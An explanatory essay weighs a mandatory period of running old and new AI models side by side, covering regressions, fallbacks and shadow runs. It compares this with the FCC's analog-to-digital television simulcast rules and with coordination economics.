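# Mandatory simulcast in a technology transition: should older AI systems be kept running alongside new ones?

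## What is parallel running, and which risks is it meant to reduce?

Parallel running means operating an old system and its replacement side by side for a limited period. The alternative is a flash cut, in which everybody moves from the old system to the new one at once. Offices face this choice when they change payroll software. American television stations broadcast both analog and digital signals for years, and for part of that time a federal rule required both to carry the same programmes. With AI models, the companies that make them have so far mostly decided for themselves whether to keep an old model running alongside a new one.

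Whether a duty to run the old and new models side by side would make anyone safer depends on what could go wrong in the changeover and what the old model would be doing in the meantime. These risks and the old model's role both depend on how an AI model reaches its users.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

Most people use hosted AI models. The developer keeps the model's weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) on its own servers or a cloud company's. Users send text to those servers and receive an answer. When the developer switches the model off, users have no copy to keep using.

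Some people use AI models through an app, where the company chooses which models are available. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations with it automatically continued with a newer model, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Businesses more often connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, or API, where each request specifies a model by name. Some of these names are fixed. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a model ID never change and that any updated version gets a new ID. Other names are aliases, which the developer can point at a different model. Google has aliases that switch automatically to the newest stable Gemini model. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists new snapshots under the name "chat-latest" on four dates between May and August 2026, and recommends a specific named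 model for production use. A customer whose program uses an alias will eventually get a different model, even if the program is never changed.

A model's behavior can change even when its name stays the same. Anthropic warns that changes to the systems around a model, such as safety classifiers and the software that routes requests, can slightly alter what users see. Providers can also change a model's settings. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at some settings, and by accident shortened it at the "Extended" setting as well. During the 25 days it took to correct the error, users who had picked Extended saw the same name in the menu.

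People build on the details of one model's behaviour, especially through prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to do a job. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of several models the same prompts for grading how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. On one of their two datasets, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the humans from 55.8% to 35.6% under one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. A developer that tests a new model only with its own prompts is therefore unlikely to know which customers will do worse.

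### Three kinds of transition harm

Stranded users are people whose equipment, software or habits work only with the legacy system, the older one being phased out. When it shuts down, they lose the service. The harm is obvious to them but not always to the company, which may see only that usage of the old model has dropped to zero.

The new system itself can also fail in ways that monitoring can detect, such as crashing or producing dangerous output. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

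A less obvious risk is regression, where the new system gets wrong a task that the old one handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call this a negative flip and measure it as the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about the loudest animal on Earth. The open model Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, the correct answer according to the answer key, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

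Average scores hide such losses. If an update fixes 100 answers and breaks 50, the new model scores higher and whoever relied on the 50 is worse off. Yu and colleagues found this pattern when they moved from version 3.1 to version 3.5 of Google's Gemini Flash Lite: agreement with the human graders rose, yet 5.7% of the grades went from right to wrong. Across the upgrades they discuss, the figure ran from 2.3% to 28.0%. (Their text describes these as shares of the older model's correct grades, but the numbers fit their own accuracy results only as shares of all grades. In the worst case, GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, the count of correct grades fell by more than a third, which cannot happen if only 28% of them are lost. The true loss there is nearer half.)

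Many tasks have no single correct answer. *MUSCLE* (2024), a paper on keeping model updates compatible with earlier versions, points out that counting flips does not work for summaries, which can get somewhat better or worse without being right or wrong. It also argues that when a new model cannot improve on an answer, it should at least stay consistent with what users expect. That seems right for users who have learned to work around a particular mistake.

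Regressions are a separate kind of harm because nothing signals that they have happened. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, describes regressions that follow a provider's update and go undetected until users complain. Users can complain only about errors they recognise, and someone who asks a model a question because they don't know the answer will find it hard to tell that last month's answer was better.

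Protecting people from one of these harms can expose them to another. Microsoft, which offers AI models through its Azure cloud service, lets customers choose what happens when a model version is retired and no longer available. Customers who have opted out of automatic upgrades get error messages from the retirement date, a failure that everyone will notice. The other settings move the customer to a newer version, either when a new default appears or when the old version expires. The application then keeps working, but it may have regressions that go unnoticed because nobody has looked for them.

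### Four jobs for the old system

When old and new systems run together, someone has to decide which output to use. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described this difficulty as the upgrade paradox. Plants that need high reliability often run several copies of the same program and use the majority's output. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the upgrade has no effect, however good it is, because the old copies outvote it. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the whole system fails. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving the old and new systems different jobs instead of equal votes. A legacy system can do four such jobs during a transition.

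An old system can keep serving people who cannot yet switch to the new one. A bus company does this when it keeps selling paper tickets after launching a phone app. In May 2026 OpenAI removed canvas, a workspace for writing and coding, from two of its current models, but let paying users keep using it for a limited time through older models. In this kind of parallel running, the user decides which system to rely on.

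The old system can take over if the new one fails. Sha and colleagues give the example of the oxygen mask in an airliner, which does much less than the pressurised cabin but delivers enough oxygen to keep passengers alive. A fallback needs some sign that the new system has gone wrong, which may be hard to find when the failure is a single bad answer. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of requests that looked riskiest back to the old model. The number of correct answers clearly rose in only one of the three cases they describe in detail, because the old model also gets things wrong that the new one gets right.

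The old system can also provide a comparison. In a shadow run, the new system receives real inputs, and people record its outputs without acting on them. A cook with a new oven thermometer might leave the old one in for a few weeks, cook by the old reading and write down the new one. This provides evidence about the new system before anyone depends on it. But a difference between the two readings does not show which thermometer is wrong, and the records are useful only if someone reviews them.

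The remaining job is to limit what the new system may do, as a household circuit breaker cuts off the current only when it gets too high. In machines, the usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed so that engineers could safely upgrade a running system even when the new part contained errors. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks. A network controls the machine by default, and a monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted controller if the machine's state gets too close to danger.

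One of their test machines was a pendulum that has to balance upright. The simple controller can rescue it from only some combinations of angle and speed, so the monitor has to step in while a rescue is still possible. The old controller's abilities therefore set the boundary within which the new one can operate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar aim, in which engineers restrict the learned controller's authority to conditions where its safety assumptions hold instead of trying to verify everything it might do. A few numbers describe a pendulum's state, but it is much less clear what the equivalent boundary would be for a model that drafts contracts. Of the four jobs, this one probably carries over least easily to a chatbot.

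| Job of the legacy system | Stranded users | Failures of the new system | Unnoticed regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving people who cannot yet move | Helps, until the old system closes | Spares only those who stay behind | Spares only those who stay behind |
| Fallback | Little help: it is a reserve, not a choice | Helps, if something detects the failure | Little help: nothing triggers it |
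| Comparison in a shadow run | No help | Can reveal some before launch | Helps, if someone examines the differences |
| Limit on the new system | No help | Helps when the failure crosses the limit | No help with errors inside the limit |

Of the four, only the shadow run does much to reduce the risk of unnoticed regressions for people who move to the new system. It is also the easiest to skip, because customers would not notice its absence.

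### Notice, staged release and storage

Several things that developers already do look like parallel running and overlap with it in practice.

A notice period is the time between the announcement of a model's retirement and the retirement itself. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, with an exception for safety or compliance concerns. The replacement is often already on sale, so customers who choose to can run both models in parallel during this period. But a notice period does not always come with a replacement. In March 2026 OpenAI gave developers six months' warning that its video model Sora 2 would leave the API and listed no replacement, so they had nothing to run alongside it.

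In a staged release, the developer gives the new model to a few users first and widens access if nothing bad happens. This limits how many people an early failure can affect. The old model still serves everyone else during the rollout, so rollback (returning users to the earlier version after a fault is found) is fairly easy. Unlike in a shadow run, the early users act on the new model's output. The old model's protection can also end on the day the rollout is complete, when a rare fault may not have appeared yet.

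Storage means keeping the weights of a retired model without offering it to anyone. This preserves the option of studying the model or bringing it back, but it doesn't help users who still depend on the model in the meantime. A stored model is also a poor fallback, because someone has to find hardware for it and reconnect the software around it before it can answer requests.

### What a mandate adds

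Developers often keep old models available voluntarily, so the case for a legal duty has to rest on what voluntary practice leaves out. One gap is certainty about how long access will last. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, to save capacity, and said it would go on serving them "until further notice". Existing customers keep access, but a hospital or a tax office can hardly plan a migration without an end date. Voluntary practice also leaves some users out. OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and tells them to contact its sales team. A large customer can do that, but someone using the free version of an app probably can't.

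A mandate would set a minimum period of parallel running that a regulator could enforce and a developer could not shorten to free up hardware. It would also apply equally to competitors, so a company that kept its old model running would not be at a disadvantage to one that wanted to shut its own down early.

It would not automatically do all four jobs. A rule that only required developers to keep the old model available for six months would help people who need more time, and would leave a working model that could serve as a fallback. It would not require anyone to run both models on the same inputs and study where they disagree, or to decide in advance what the new model may not do. A legislator worried mainly about unnoticed regressions could pass that rule, see every developer comply, and still not learn whether the new models had any.

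## What did the FCC require when television went digital, and did it protect viewers?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American television stations, required most of them to broadcast both an analog and a digital signal until full-power stations gave up analog in June 2009. About 97.5% of homes were ready by then. For a time, the FCC also required stations to show the same programmes on both signals. That rule sounds the most protective, but it was in force for only 19 months and was repealed almost five years before the switch-off, so most of the protection must have come from other parts of the arrangement.

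### Why old sets could not show the new signal

An analog station sends pictures and sound as a continuously varying wave, while a digital station sends them as a stream of zeros and ones. A television built for NTSC, the American analog standard, can't decode that stream, so its owner needs a new set or a converter box that turns the digital signal into an analog one.

The FCC chose this incompatibility before anyone knew the new system would be digital. The goal in the late 1980s was high-definition television, with about twice the vertical and horizontal resolution of NTSC. In *Advanced Television Systems and Their Impact on the Existing Television Broadcast Service* (1990), the FCC considered a compatible design called augmentation. Stations would have kept their NTSC signal and sent extra picture detail on additional frequencies. Old sets would have kept working, and new sets would have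 combined the two signals.

The FCC rejected augmentation partly because there was too little spectrum for it. An American television channel occupies 6 megahertz (MHz) of the airwaves. FCC studies found that only about 79% of stations could get an extra 3 MHz next to their existing channel, and only about 73% could get an extra 6 MHz. The other stations would have had to send the extra detail on a separate frequency, and sets that could combine the two signals would have cost more. Augmentation would also have kept the limits of NTSC, the 1953 colour standard. So the FCC decided on a new signal, designed independently of NTSC, that would fit into one ordinary channel. It mentioned briefly that a fully digital system might still be developed. One was, and in 1996 the FCC adopted the digital standard now called ATSC 1.0, which stations have since begun to replace with ATSC 3.0.

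### The loan of a second channel

With the new design, a station could no longer reach old and new sets with one signal. Converting its only channel overnight would cut off every viewer without new equipment, but if it waited until its viewers had the equipment, anyone who bought it early would have nothing to watch on it.

The FCC lent each existing station a second 6 MHz channel. Under the terms in *Advanced Television Systems and Their Impact Upon the Existing Television Broadcast Service* (1995), the station would use both channels during the transition, then stop analog broadcasting and give one channel back. The FCC called this a one-for-one exchange that would leave broadcasters with no more spectrum than before. Congress made the return a condition in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and FCC (1998) announced that the condition would appear on every television licence granted after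 that year.

The FCC recorded objections to the plan in *Advanced Television Systems* (1997). The Community Broadcasters Association, which represented low-power stations that were not going to get a second channel, called the plan a waste of spectrum and private money. It wanted stations to be free to convert on their existing channel at any time, which would have meant a flash cut at each station. The Media Access Project, an advocacy group, thought broadcasters should get only enough spectrum for one free digital programme service. The FCC replied that engineers had built the digital standard around 6 MHz channels, and that changing the channel width so late would delay the conversion.

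The objectors had a point about the spectrum that parallel broadcasting tied up, because others wanted it. The FCC expected the end of the transition to release 24 MHz for police, fire and other emergency services and another 84 MHz for new wireless services (FCC, 2004). It therefore had to plan from the start for how the parallel period would end, and this shaped its rules about programmes more than concern for analog viewers did.

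### Keeping the signal and copying the programmes

The FCC imposed two duties that are easily confused. The on-air duty required stations to keep broadcasting their analog channel, and the simulcast duty required them to carry the same programmes on both channels. A station that showed a football match on its analog channel and a cookery programme on its digital one would have met the on-air duty but failed the simulcast duty.

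The FCC's first and longest-lasting requirement was that stations keep broadcasting in analog. In 1988 it tentatively decided that service to analog (NTSC) sets had to continue for at least a transition period. In 1992 it said it would consider requests to give up the analog channel early, but only case by case. The terms were still fairly strict near the end. FCC (2008) let a station end analog service before the national shutoff date if this was necessary to build its own or another station's digital facilities, and if it told viewers how to keep receiving the station. In the last 90 days before that date, a station needed only to notify the FCC a month ahead and warn its viewers.

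The on-air duty kept a picture on the screen for households with old sets. Whether the simulcast duty also helped them depended on which channel had to copy the other, and the FCC changed its position on that.

### Which channel had to copy the other

The 1992 version would have required stations to show the new channel's programmes on the old one. Stations would have had six years to apply for and build their new facilities. A year after that, they would have had to show half of the new channel's programming on analog as well, and two years later, all of it. The FCC explained in 1995 that it had worried stations would move their best programmes to high definition and leave people with old sets much worse off. It had also hoped to make new sets cheaper, because manufacturers could leave out the parts needed to receive analog if the two channels did not develop into separate services.

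Advances in digital compression then made the 1992 rule unworkable. A digital channel could carry either one high-definition programme or four programmes of ordinary quality at once, and a station that carried four could not copy them all onto its single analog channel. The FCC had also stopped worrying that stations would remove programmes from their analog schedules, since nearly all their viewers would be watching analog in the early years.

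It therefore proposed the reverse, that the digital channel would have to carry everything on the analog channel except commercials and promotions. The FCC was now thinking about the last day of analog, when some people would still be watching because they had not heard about the change or could not afford new equipment. It would then have to either cut them off or let analog continue and give up the spectrum. If the analog channel had its own programmes, even people with digital sets would have a reason to keep watching it, and more people would lose something when it closed.

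The 1992 duty would have helped viewers who stayed with the old system, while the 1995 proposal helped those who had moved to the new one and made the old system easier to close. The 1995 proposal did nothing for viewers with an old set and no converter box.

A rule for AI could also work in either direction. It could help people who stay with an old model by requiring developers to keep adding new features to it, or help people who move by requiring the new model to do everything the old one did, which would amount to a ban on regressions. The second kind of rule would be harder to follow in AI than in television, because a station can send the same recording to two transmitters, but a developer can't copy one model's answers to every possible question into another.

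### The rule in force, and its repeal

According to the FCC, ABC and CBS wanted a simulcast duty from the outset, while NBC wanted one limited to 50% so that stations could experiment. The National Association of Broadcasters thought an early duty would be counterproductive, but accepted that one phased in near the end of the transition could protect the remaining analog viewers. The main argument against an early duty was that few people would pay for a new television to watch what they could already see on their old one.

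The FCC accepted this. In April 1997 it decided to require no simulcasting for the first years and then phase it in. Stations had to carry 50% of their analog channel's video programming on their digital channel by April 2003, 75% by April 2004, and 100% from April 2005 until analog broadcasting ended.

The simulcast rule also required stations to stay on the air in digital, because a station cannot copy 18 hours of analog programmes onto a digital transmitter that it runs for only six. Public television's representatives petitioned the FCC for an exemption in 1997, arguing that many of their stations could not afford the electricity alone. They warned that some stations might cut their analog hours to have less to copy. The rule was meant to smooth the end of analog, but such cuts would have reduced analog service years early. The FCC rejected the request as premature in 1998, but gave noncommercial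 stations a six-month waiver when the 50% step arrived in April 2003.

The FCC also never settled what counted as simulcasting. In 1997 it described the duty only in general terms and promised a clear definition later. Stations that had to reach 75% therefore could not be sure whether, for example, a film counted if the digital channel showed it two hours after the analog one. In August 2004 the FCC voted to drop the duty and remarked that it therefore no longer had to define simulcasting. The repeal took effect that November, so the 100% step never applied.

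The FCC gave two reasons for the repeal. Stations were generally simulcasting anyway, so the transition did not need the rule. The FCC also had evidence that the rule might be making it harder to distribute high-definition programmes to stations, and it was counting on those programmes to sell digital sets.

These reasons are slightly in tension. If stations were already copying nearly everything, the rule could not have been holding back very much. Both reasons can be true only if the rule mattered just for the few hours a week when a station wanted to show something special in high definition that was not on its analog channel. That seems plausible, but it means that the rule and its repeal each probably had only modest benefits.

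The cable industry's trade association objected that viewers could lose programmes at switch-off if some existed only on analog. The FCC agreed that this could happen but said it could deal with the problem closer to the end. It described the repeal as "for the time being" and promised to keep considering whether to bring the duty back. Fourteen months before the planned switch-off, it adopted an order for the final stage whose list of new rules contains no simulcast duty.

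In 2004 the FCC still required stations to run their digital transmitters. Affiliates of the four biggest networks in the 30 largest markets already had to broadcast in digital whenever they broadcast in analog. Smaller stations had to broadcast in digital for 75% of their analog hours, including prime time, rising to 100% in April 2005. Broadcasters' trade groups asked the FCC to keep the requirement at 75%, which for a round-the-clock station would have left only the least popular hours, such as the middle of the night, without digital service. The FCC refused, arguing that more digital hours would help sell digital sets and encourage programme makers and advertisers to invest. After the repeal, most stations still had to send two signals but could fill them with different programmes.

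The FCC made exceptions for stations that could not afford two transmitters. Satellite stations are ground-based stations that rebroadcast a larger station's programmes to thinly populated areas. They often lost money even with one transmitter, and some owners said they might close them if they had to run two. The FCC let them hand back one channel, continue in analog and switch directly to digital by the end of the transition, which is known as a flash cut. If the FCC had insisted that they broadcast both signals, viewers in those places might have had no television, analog or digital.

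### From an 85% test to a fixed date

In 1992, the FCC first planned a 15-year transition. In 1997 it set a target of 2006, and a few months later Congress put that year into law but allowed for a later date. According to *Telecommunications* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analog would end in December 2006 or when 85% of households could receive digital signals, whichever came later. The test applied market by market, so analog could have ended in one city and continued in another.

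This gave viewers some assurance that analog would stay on while most of them still depended on it. But the 85% test protected the people most at risk poorly, because it would have allowed a switch-off that left out as many as 15% of homes in a market. It also gave households no date to prepare for. The counting was uncertain too, since in August 2004, a little over two years before the deadline, the FCC was still considering how to interpret parts of the law that contained the test.

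By then, households were switching to digital more slowly than stations were. In July 2004, 1,423 stations were broadcasting in digital, including every affiliate of the big four networks in the 30 largest markets. The GAO repeated that month that the 2006 deadline seemed unlikely to be met, and described the remaining challenge as getting households to buy digital sets or converter boxes. Parallel broadcasting had given viewers years to prepare, but it gave many of them no reason to buy the new equipment.

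Congress then replaced the test with a fixed date. According to the FCC, the Digital Television and Public Safety Act of 2005 required full-power stations to stop analog broadcasting after February 17, 2009, regardless of what share of homes was ready. The law also created coupons to help people buy converter boxes. Each household could request two $40 coupons from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department.

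### The trial in Wilmington

On September 8, 2008, five months before the national date, the commercial stations in Wilmington, North Carolina, voluntarily switched off analog as a trial. The FCC sent staff to the city beforehand, and local stations publicised the change heavily. Most viewers were prepared. But some who had properly connected a converter box still lost WECT, the local NBC station, because its digital signal did not reach as far as its analog signal had.

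Those viewers suffered a regression, in the sense used earlier for AI models. Parallel broadcasting let anyone with a box compare the two signals, but it could expose such regressions only in part, because the digital signal that viewers could test was often not the one they would end up with. Since 2001 the FCC had allowed stations to begin with weaker digital transmitters that covered little more than their home community. Many stations were also going to move their digital service to a different channel at the end of the transition, some of them to the channel their analog signal was using. For those moves, the FCC set February 17, 2009 itself as the construction deadline. A station returning to its analog channel could not start its final digital service there until the analog signal had ended.

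The FCC tried to limit the losses. A station with an exceptional technical problem could start with reduced facilities only if it still reached at least 85% of the people it had served before. If it could not reach all of them, it had to warn viewers.

### The postponement, and who was still unready

In January 2009, millions of people seemed likely to lose television service. The coupon programme had reached its spending limit and was putting applicants on a waiting list. According to NTIA, the audience-measurement company Nielsen estimated that 6.5 million households were unprepared. In February, Congress and President Obama postponed the switch-off by four months, to June 12, and provided more money for preparations. By early June, the number of unprepared households had fallen to 2.8 million.

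Nielsen counted a home as unready if it relied entirely on an antenna and had neither a digital set nor a converter box, as Multichannel News explained in *Nielsen*. Nielsen's *800000 homes have upgraded to dtv since june 12 transition* (2009) includes the whole series of these counts from December to late June.

| Date | Stage | All homes | White | African American | Hispanic | Under 35 | Over 55 |
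|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 21, 2008 | Eight weeks before the first date | 6.8% | 5.6% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| February 15, 2009 | Two days before the first date | 4.4% | 3.6% | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| June 7, 2009 | Five days before the new date | 2.5% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| June 14, 2009 | Two days after switch-off | 2.2% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
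| June 28, 2009 | Sixteen days after switch-off | 1.5% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

Viewers seem to have prepared faster when they believed the deadline or faced a blank screen than during the four extra months of analog. In the eight weeks before the original February date, the unready share fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week. Over the next 16 weeks, with the deadline pushed back, it fell by only 0.12 points a week. It then fell by 0.33 points a week in the three weeks around the June switch-off. The spring slowdown is hard to explain by saying that only reluctant viewers were left, because those left in June were presumably more reluctant still, and 40% of them got ready in three weeks.

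The four-month postponement still helped, though less than the headline numbers suggest. If the switch-off had gone ahead in February, around 5 million homes would have started without a usable signal, compared with about 2.5 million in June. Some would have caught up within weeks. If they had done so at the June rate, about 2.6% of homes would still have been unready in early March, compared with 1.5% at the end of June. The 2.6% is a rough estimate and probably too low, because people on the coupon waiting list could not have caught up as quickly.

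The gains were also uneven. African American homes were about twice as likely as white homes to be unready in mid-February, and about three times as likely by the end of June. Every group improved, but the homes still unready came increasingly from groups that had been behind at the start. Officials had expected older people to be less prepared and singled them out for help, but Multichannel News reported that they were consistently the most prepared group. Perhaps the publicity worked on them, or perhaps older people watch more television and had more reason to act.

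Some of the "completely unready" homes could still pick up analog signals from Mexico or Canada, or from translators, the small relay transmitters that serve mountainous areas, according to The Media Leader's *America turns off analogue TV signal* (2009). The national deadline did not apply to translators. But Nielsen's definition leaves out the old kitchen set in a home with cable in the living room. It also leaves out viewers who had a converter box but poor reception, like those in Wilmington, because it measures whether people had equipment rather than whether the equipment worked.

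Only about 970 of the country's roughly 1,800 stations ended analog broadcasts on June 12, as TV Technology reported in *U.S. Households With No TV Now Number 2.1 Million*. Many had stopped earlier, including on the original February date, so much of the country had a staggered switch-off even though Congress had set a single date.

### Berlin did it in nine months

Berlin started digital broadcasts on November 1, 2002, on a schedule that the regional media authority, mabb, had agreed on with the broadcasters. At first, eight of the city's eleven analog stations were also available in digital. On February 28, 2003, the national commercial broadcasters stopped analog transmission, and the public broadcasters moved their analog signals to weaker frequencies. All remaining analog signals went off on August 4, according to DVB's *Berlin first for all-digital TV* (2003), or on August 8, according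 to the GAO, which sent staff to Germany to study the transition.

For viewers of the commercial channels, the parallel period lasted only four months. Anyone who had ignored the publicity lost those channels in February but kept the public ones, which gave them a clear warning.

Berlin had a much easier job than the United States. Of its 1.8 million households, 1.5 million had cable and about 150,000 had satellite dishes, and neither group needed new equipment for the sets connected to those services. The GAO estimated that about 160,000 households relied on an antenna. Berlin was also flat and far from other big cities whose signals might interfere. It had an unusually large number of television frequencies because East and West Berlin had each had their own.

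Viewers also had something to gain by switching. The number of channels rose from 12 to 21, and converter boxes cost between €88 and €279, according to DW's *Berlin's TV Goes Digital* (2003). Cable typically cost a little under €15 a month, so a subscriber who cancelled it and accepted fewer channels could recover the price of the cheapest box in about six months. Low-income households that relied on an antenna could get a box free, with mabb and the city's welfare office sharing the cost. Mabb also paid the commercial broadcasters' extra transmission costs for five years.

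Still, about 20,000 of 170,000 analog households had not bought a box, according to a DW figure repeated in TV Technology's *Is DTV the Last Chance for Terrestrial TV?*. That is around 12% of the households that needed one, but only about 1% of all households in the city, since so many had cable. The project's leader reported around 500 calls to the hotline, mostly ordinary questions about how to use the box. These numbers look good next to the American ones, but the share of all households left without a box is bound to be low in a city where more than four fifths of homes have cable.

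### What did the protecting?

The GAO credited Berlin's quick success to publicity, subsidised boxes for poor households, and an early, fixed date that everyone took seriously. It did not list the parallel signal as a cause. Its evidence came mostly from interviews with the officials and companies involved, and no similar city tried the same thing without subsidies or publicity, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the American figures also support the GAO's explanation.

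Of the sets that became ready in the last few months before June 12, 77% were connected to a converter box, 19% to cable and 4% to satellite, MediaPost reported in *Nielsen Finds Many Homes Still Without TV, Others Using Bootleg Analog Signals*. Households that had moved much earlier had mostly taken up cable or satellite. The late movers seem to have wanted to keep free television on the set they already owned, which a converter allowed. Some would no doubt have bought one without a $40 coupon, but for the poorest, a subsidy could determine whether they had television at all.

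The effect of publicity is harder to judge, because officials increased it as the deadline approached and coupon money returned. The evidence that the fixed date had an effect is somewhat better, since preparation slowed when Congress moved the date and sped up again when the new one arrived.

The simulcast duty seems to have done the least. Only its weaker stages took effect, for a year and a half, and they applied to stations that were mostly simulcasting already. The duty benefited people who had bought digital equipment. The best argument for it is that it served as insurance. If stations had begun to keep popular programmes on analog alone, the switch-off would have been much harder, and the FCC would have wanted a rule already in place.

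The duty to keep analog signals on the air protected viewers far more, at least while it lasted. Without an analog signal, a household with an old set would have lost television at the start of the transition instead of the end, and converters could not have helped until shops sold them. But stations had a strong motive to keep broadcasting in analog even without the duty, because their audience, and therefore their advertising income, was there. It is unclear how many would have stopped early if they had been allowed to, though those whose transmitters were losing money might have.

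The United States spent part of its parallel period on work that Berlin didn't need to do. When the first big-city stations faced their digital deadline in May 1999, most of the country's stations had years left to build, and receiver prices had not yet fallen. By the time Berlin began, boxes were cheap enough for a welfare office to give away. A fair comparison with Berlin's nine months would therefore start the American clock much later, perhaps in 2004, when most stations were on the air in digital and the main task left was equipping the remaining households. Even then, the United States took about five years.

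## Why do parallel periods last longer than planned?

The end of American analog television slipped from the end of 2006 to June 2009, as Jeffrey Hart recounts. The country's next television transition began in 2017 and has no end date. Transitions run late partly because preparation takes longer than people expect. But even competent parties who all prefer the new system can delay, because each has a reason to wait if switching benefits them only when others switch too.

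### A game with two stable outcomes

A television station can stay with the old standard or give its whole channel to the new one. A company that makes television sets can keep building sets for the old standard only, or add a tuner for the new standard to every set. Suppose their profits are as follows, with the station's first.

| | Set maker stays | Set maker moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Station stays** | 4, 4 | 4, 1 |
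| **Station moves** | 1, 4 | 6, 6 |

The station and the set maker would both like to end up with 6. But if the station expects the set maker to stay, it earns 4 by staying and only 1 by moving, so it stays. The set maker faces the same choice. Once both have moved, neither wants to go back. Both staying and both moving are stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither party can do better by changing its choice alone. The station should move only if it thinks the set maker is more than 60% likely to move.

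Switching looks easy when there are only two parties. Farrell and Saloner (1985) proved in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not get trapped in an inferior standard. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains the reasoning. If the station moves first, the set maker sees this and follows, because 6 is better than 4. The station can predict that, so it moves. This works less well with many parties, because whoever goes first has to trust a long chain of others to reason the same way. Farrell and Saloner also found that firms can stay stuck when they have incomplete information, such as when they are unsure what the others want.

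Even parties who have agreed to move can keep putting it off. Farrell and Klemperer describe a model by Ostrovsky and Schwarz in which each party picks a target date, but small accidents make it move a little early or late. Suppose the station and the set maker aim for the same day, so each has an even chance of moving first. If the station was going to be first, waiting one more day spares it a day alone on the new standard, and it earns 4 instead of 1. If it was going to be second, waiting means losing a day on the shared new standard, and it earns 4 instead of 6. Waiting gains 3 half the time and loses 2 the other half, so the station does better on average by waiting. The same is true for the set maker, so both keep postponing, although both would be better off if they had already moved.

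A fixed end date can get both the station and the set maker to switch, even though it binds only the station. Suppose the law forbids the old signal after a certain day, so a station that stays with it earns 0. Moving earns the station 6 or 1, depending on what the set maker does, so the station moves either way. The set maker expects this and moves as well.

A deadline works only if the set maker believes it will hold, because the maker must redesign its sets well beforehand. If the maker thinks the station will move only when forced to, it should add the new tuner only if it thinks the deadline has more than a 60% chance of holding. A regulator that has already postponed the deadline twice may have trouble convincing anyone that the chance is that high.

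A fixed date can also force people to adopt a worse standard. If the new standard turned out to be worth only 3 to each company, both would be better off staying with the old one, and the law would leave each of them worse off by 1. In January 1992, the economics staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, made a similar objection to the FCC. They said that nobody could yet know whether advanced television would be worth its cost, and that both compulsory simulcasting and a fixed end date for analog might be inefficient. They wanted to let broadcasters choose their own mix of old and new. That would have protected the public from a bad standard, but if the standard was good, it would have left stations and set makers waiting for each other.

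### Too slow or too fast

The station and the set maker started from scratch, but in most transitions many people already own equipment for the old system. Economists call these people the installed base. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that an installed base can make a market switch to a new technology too slowly or too quickly.

Adoption can move too slowly because early adopters bear most of the disadvantages while the two systems are incompatible. The first buyers of high-definition sets paid the most and had the least to watch. They also gave stations a reason to make high-definition programmes, which benefited later buyers. Early adopters aren't paid for this benefit, so too few people go first. Farrell and Saloner compared this elsewhere to penguins that want to dive for fish but worry that the first one in will be eaten.

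A market can also move too fast, because new customers ignore the effect of their choice on existing users. Suppose 1,000 new customers would each gain $30 by choosing the new system over the old one. If they do, shops stock fewer accessories for the old system, and its 2,000 existing users each lose $20. The existing users' total loss of $40,000 exceeds the new customers' gain of $30,000, but the new customers still choose the new system because they don't bear that loss. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum, and they call it excess inertia when a market moves too slowly.

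A duty to keep the old system running is a remedy for excess momentum. It protects existing users but reduces the pressure to switch, so if a market is already moving too slowly, it probably delays the transition further. A regulator therefore needs to judge whether the market is likely to move too fast or too slowly. Farrell and Shapiro (1992), in *Standard Setting in High-Definition Television*, thought the FCC was more worried about stranding people than about excess inertia. They were more concerned about a slow start and doubted that many Americans would have high-definition television at home before 2000, partly because engineers could cheaply improve the old analog standard in the meantime, making the new one less attractive.

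### Do converters speed things up?

A converter lets people use one system with equipment built for the other. Economists have found that it can lengthen a transition, although it might also shorten one because fewer people need to replace what they own.

*Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) found that markets often choose badly between incompatible technologies, and that converters can make the result worse. According to *The Economics of Networks*, this happens because some people buy the inferior technology with a converter when they would otherwise have bought the better one. The converter gives them only part of the benefit of full compatibility, and everyone else loses the benefit of having them on the same system.

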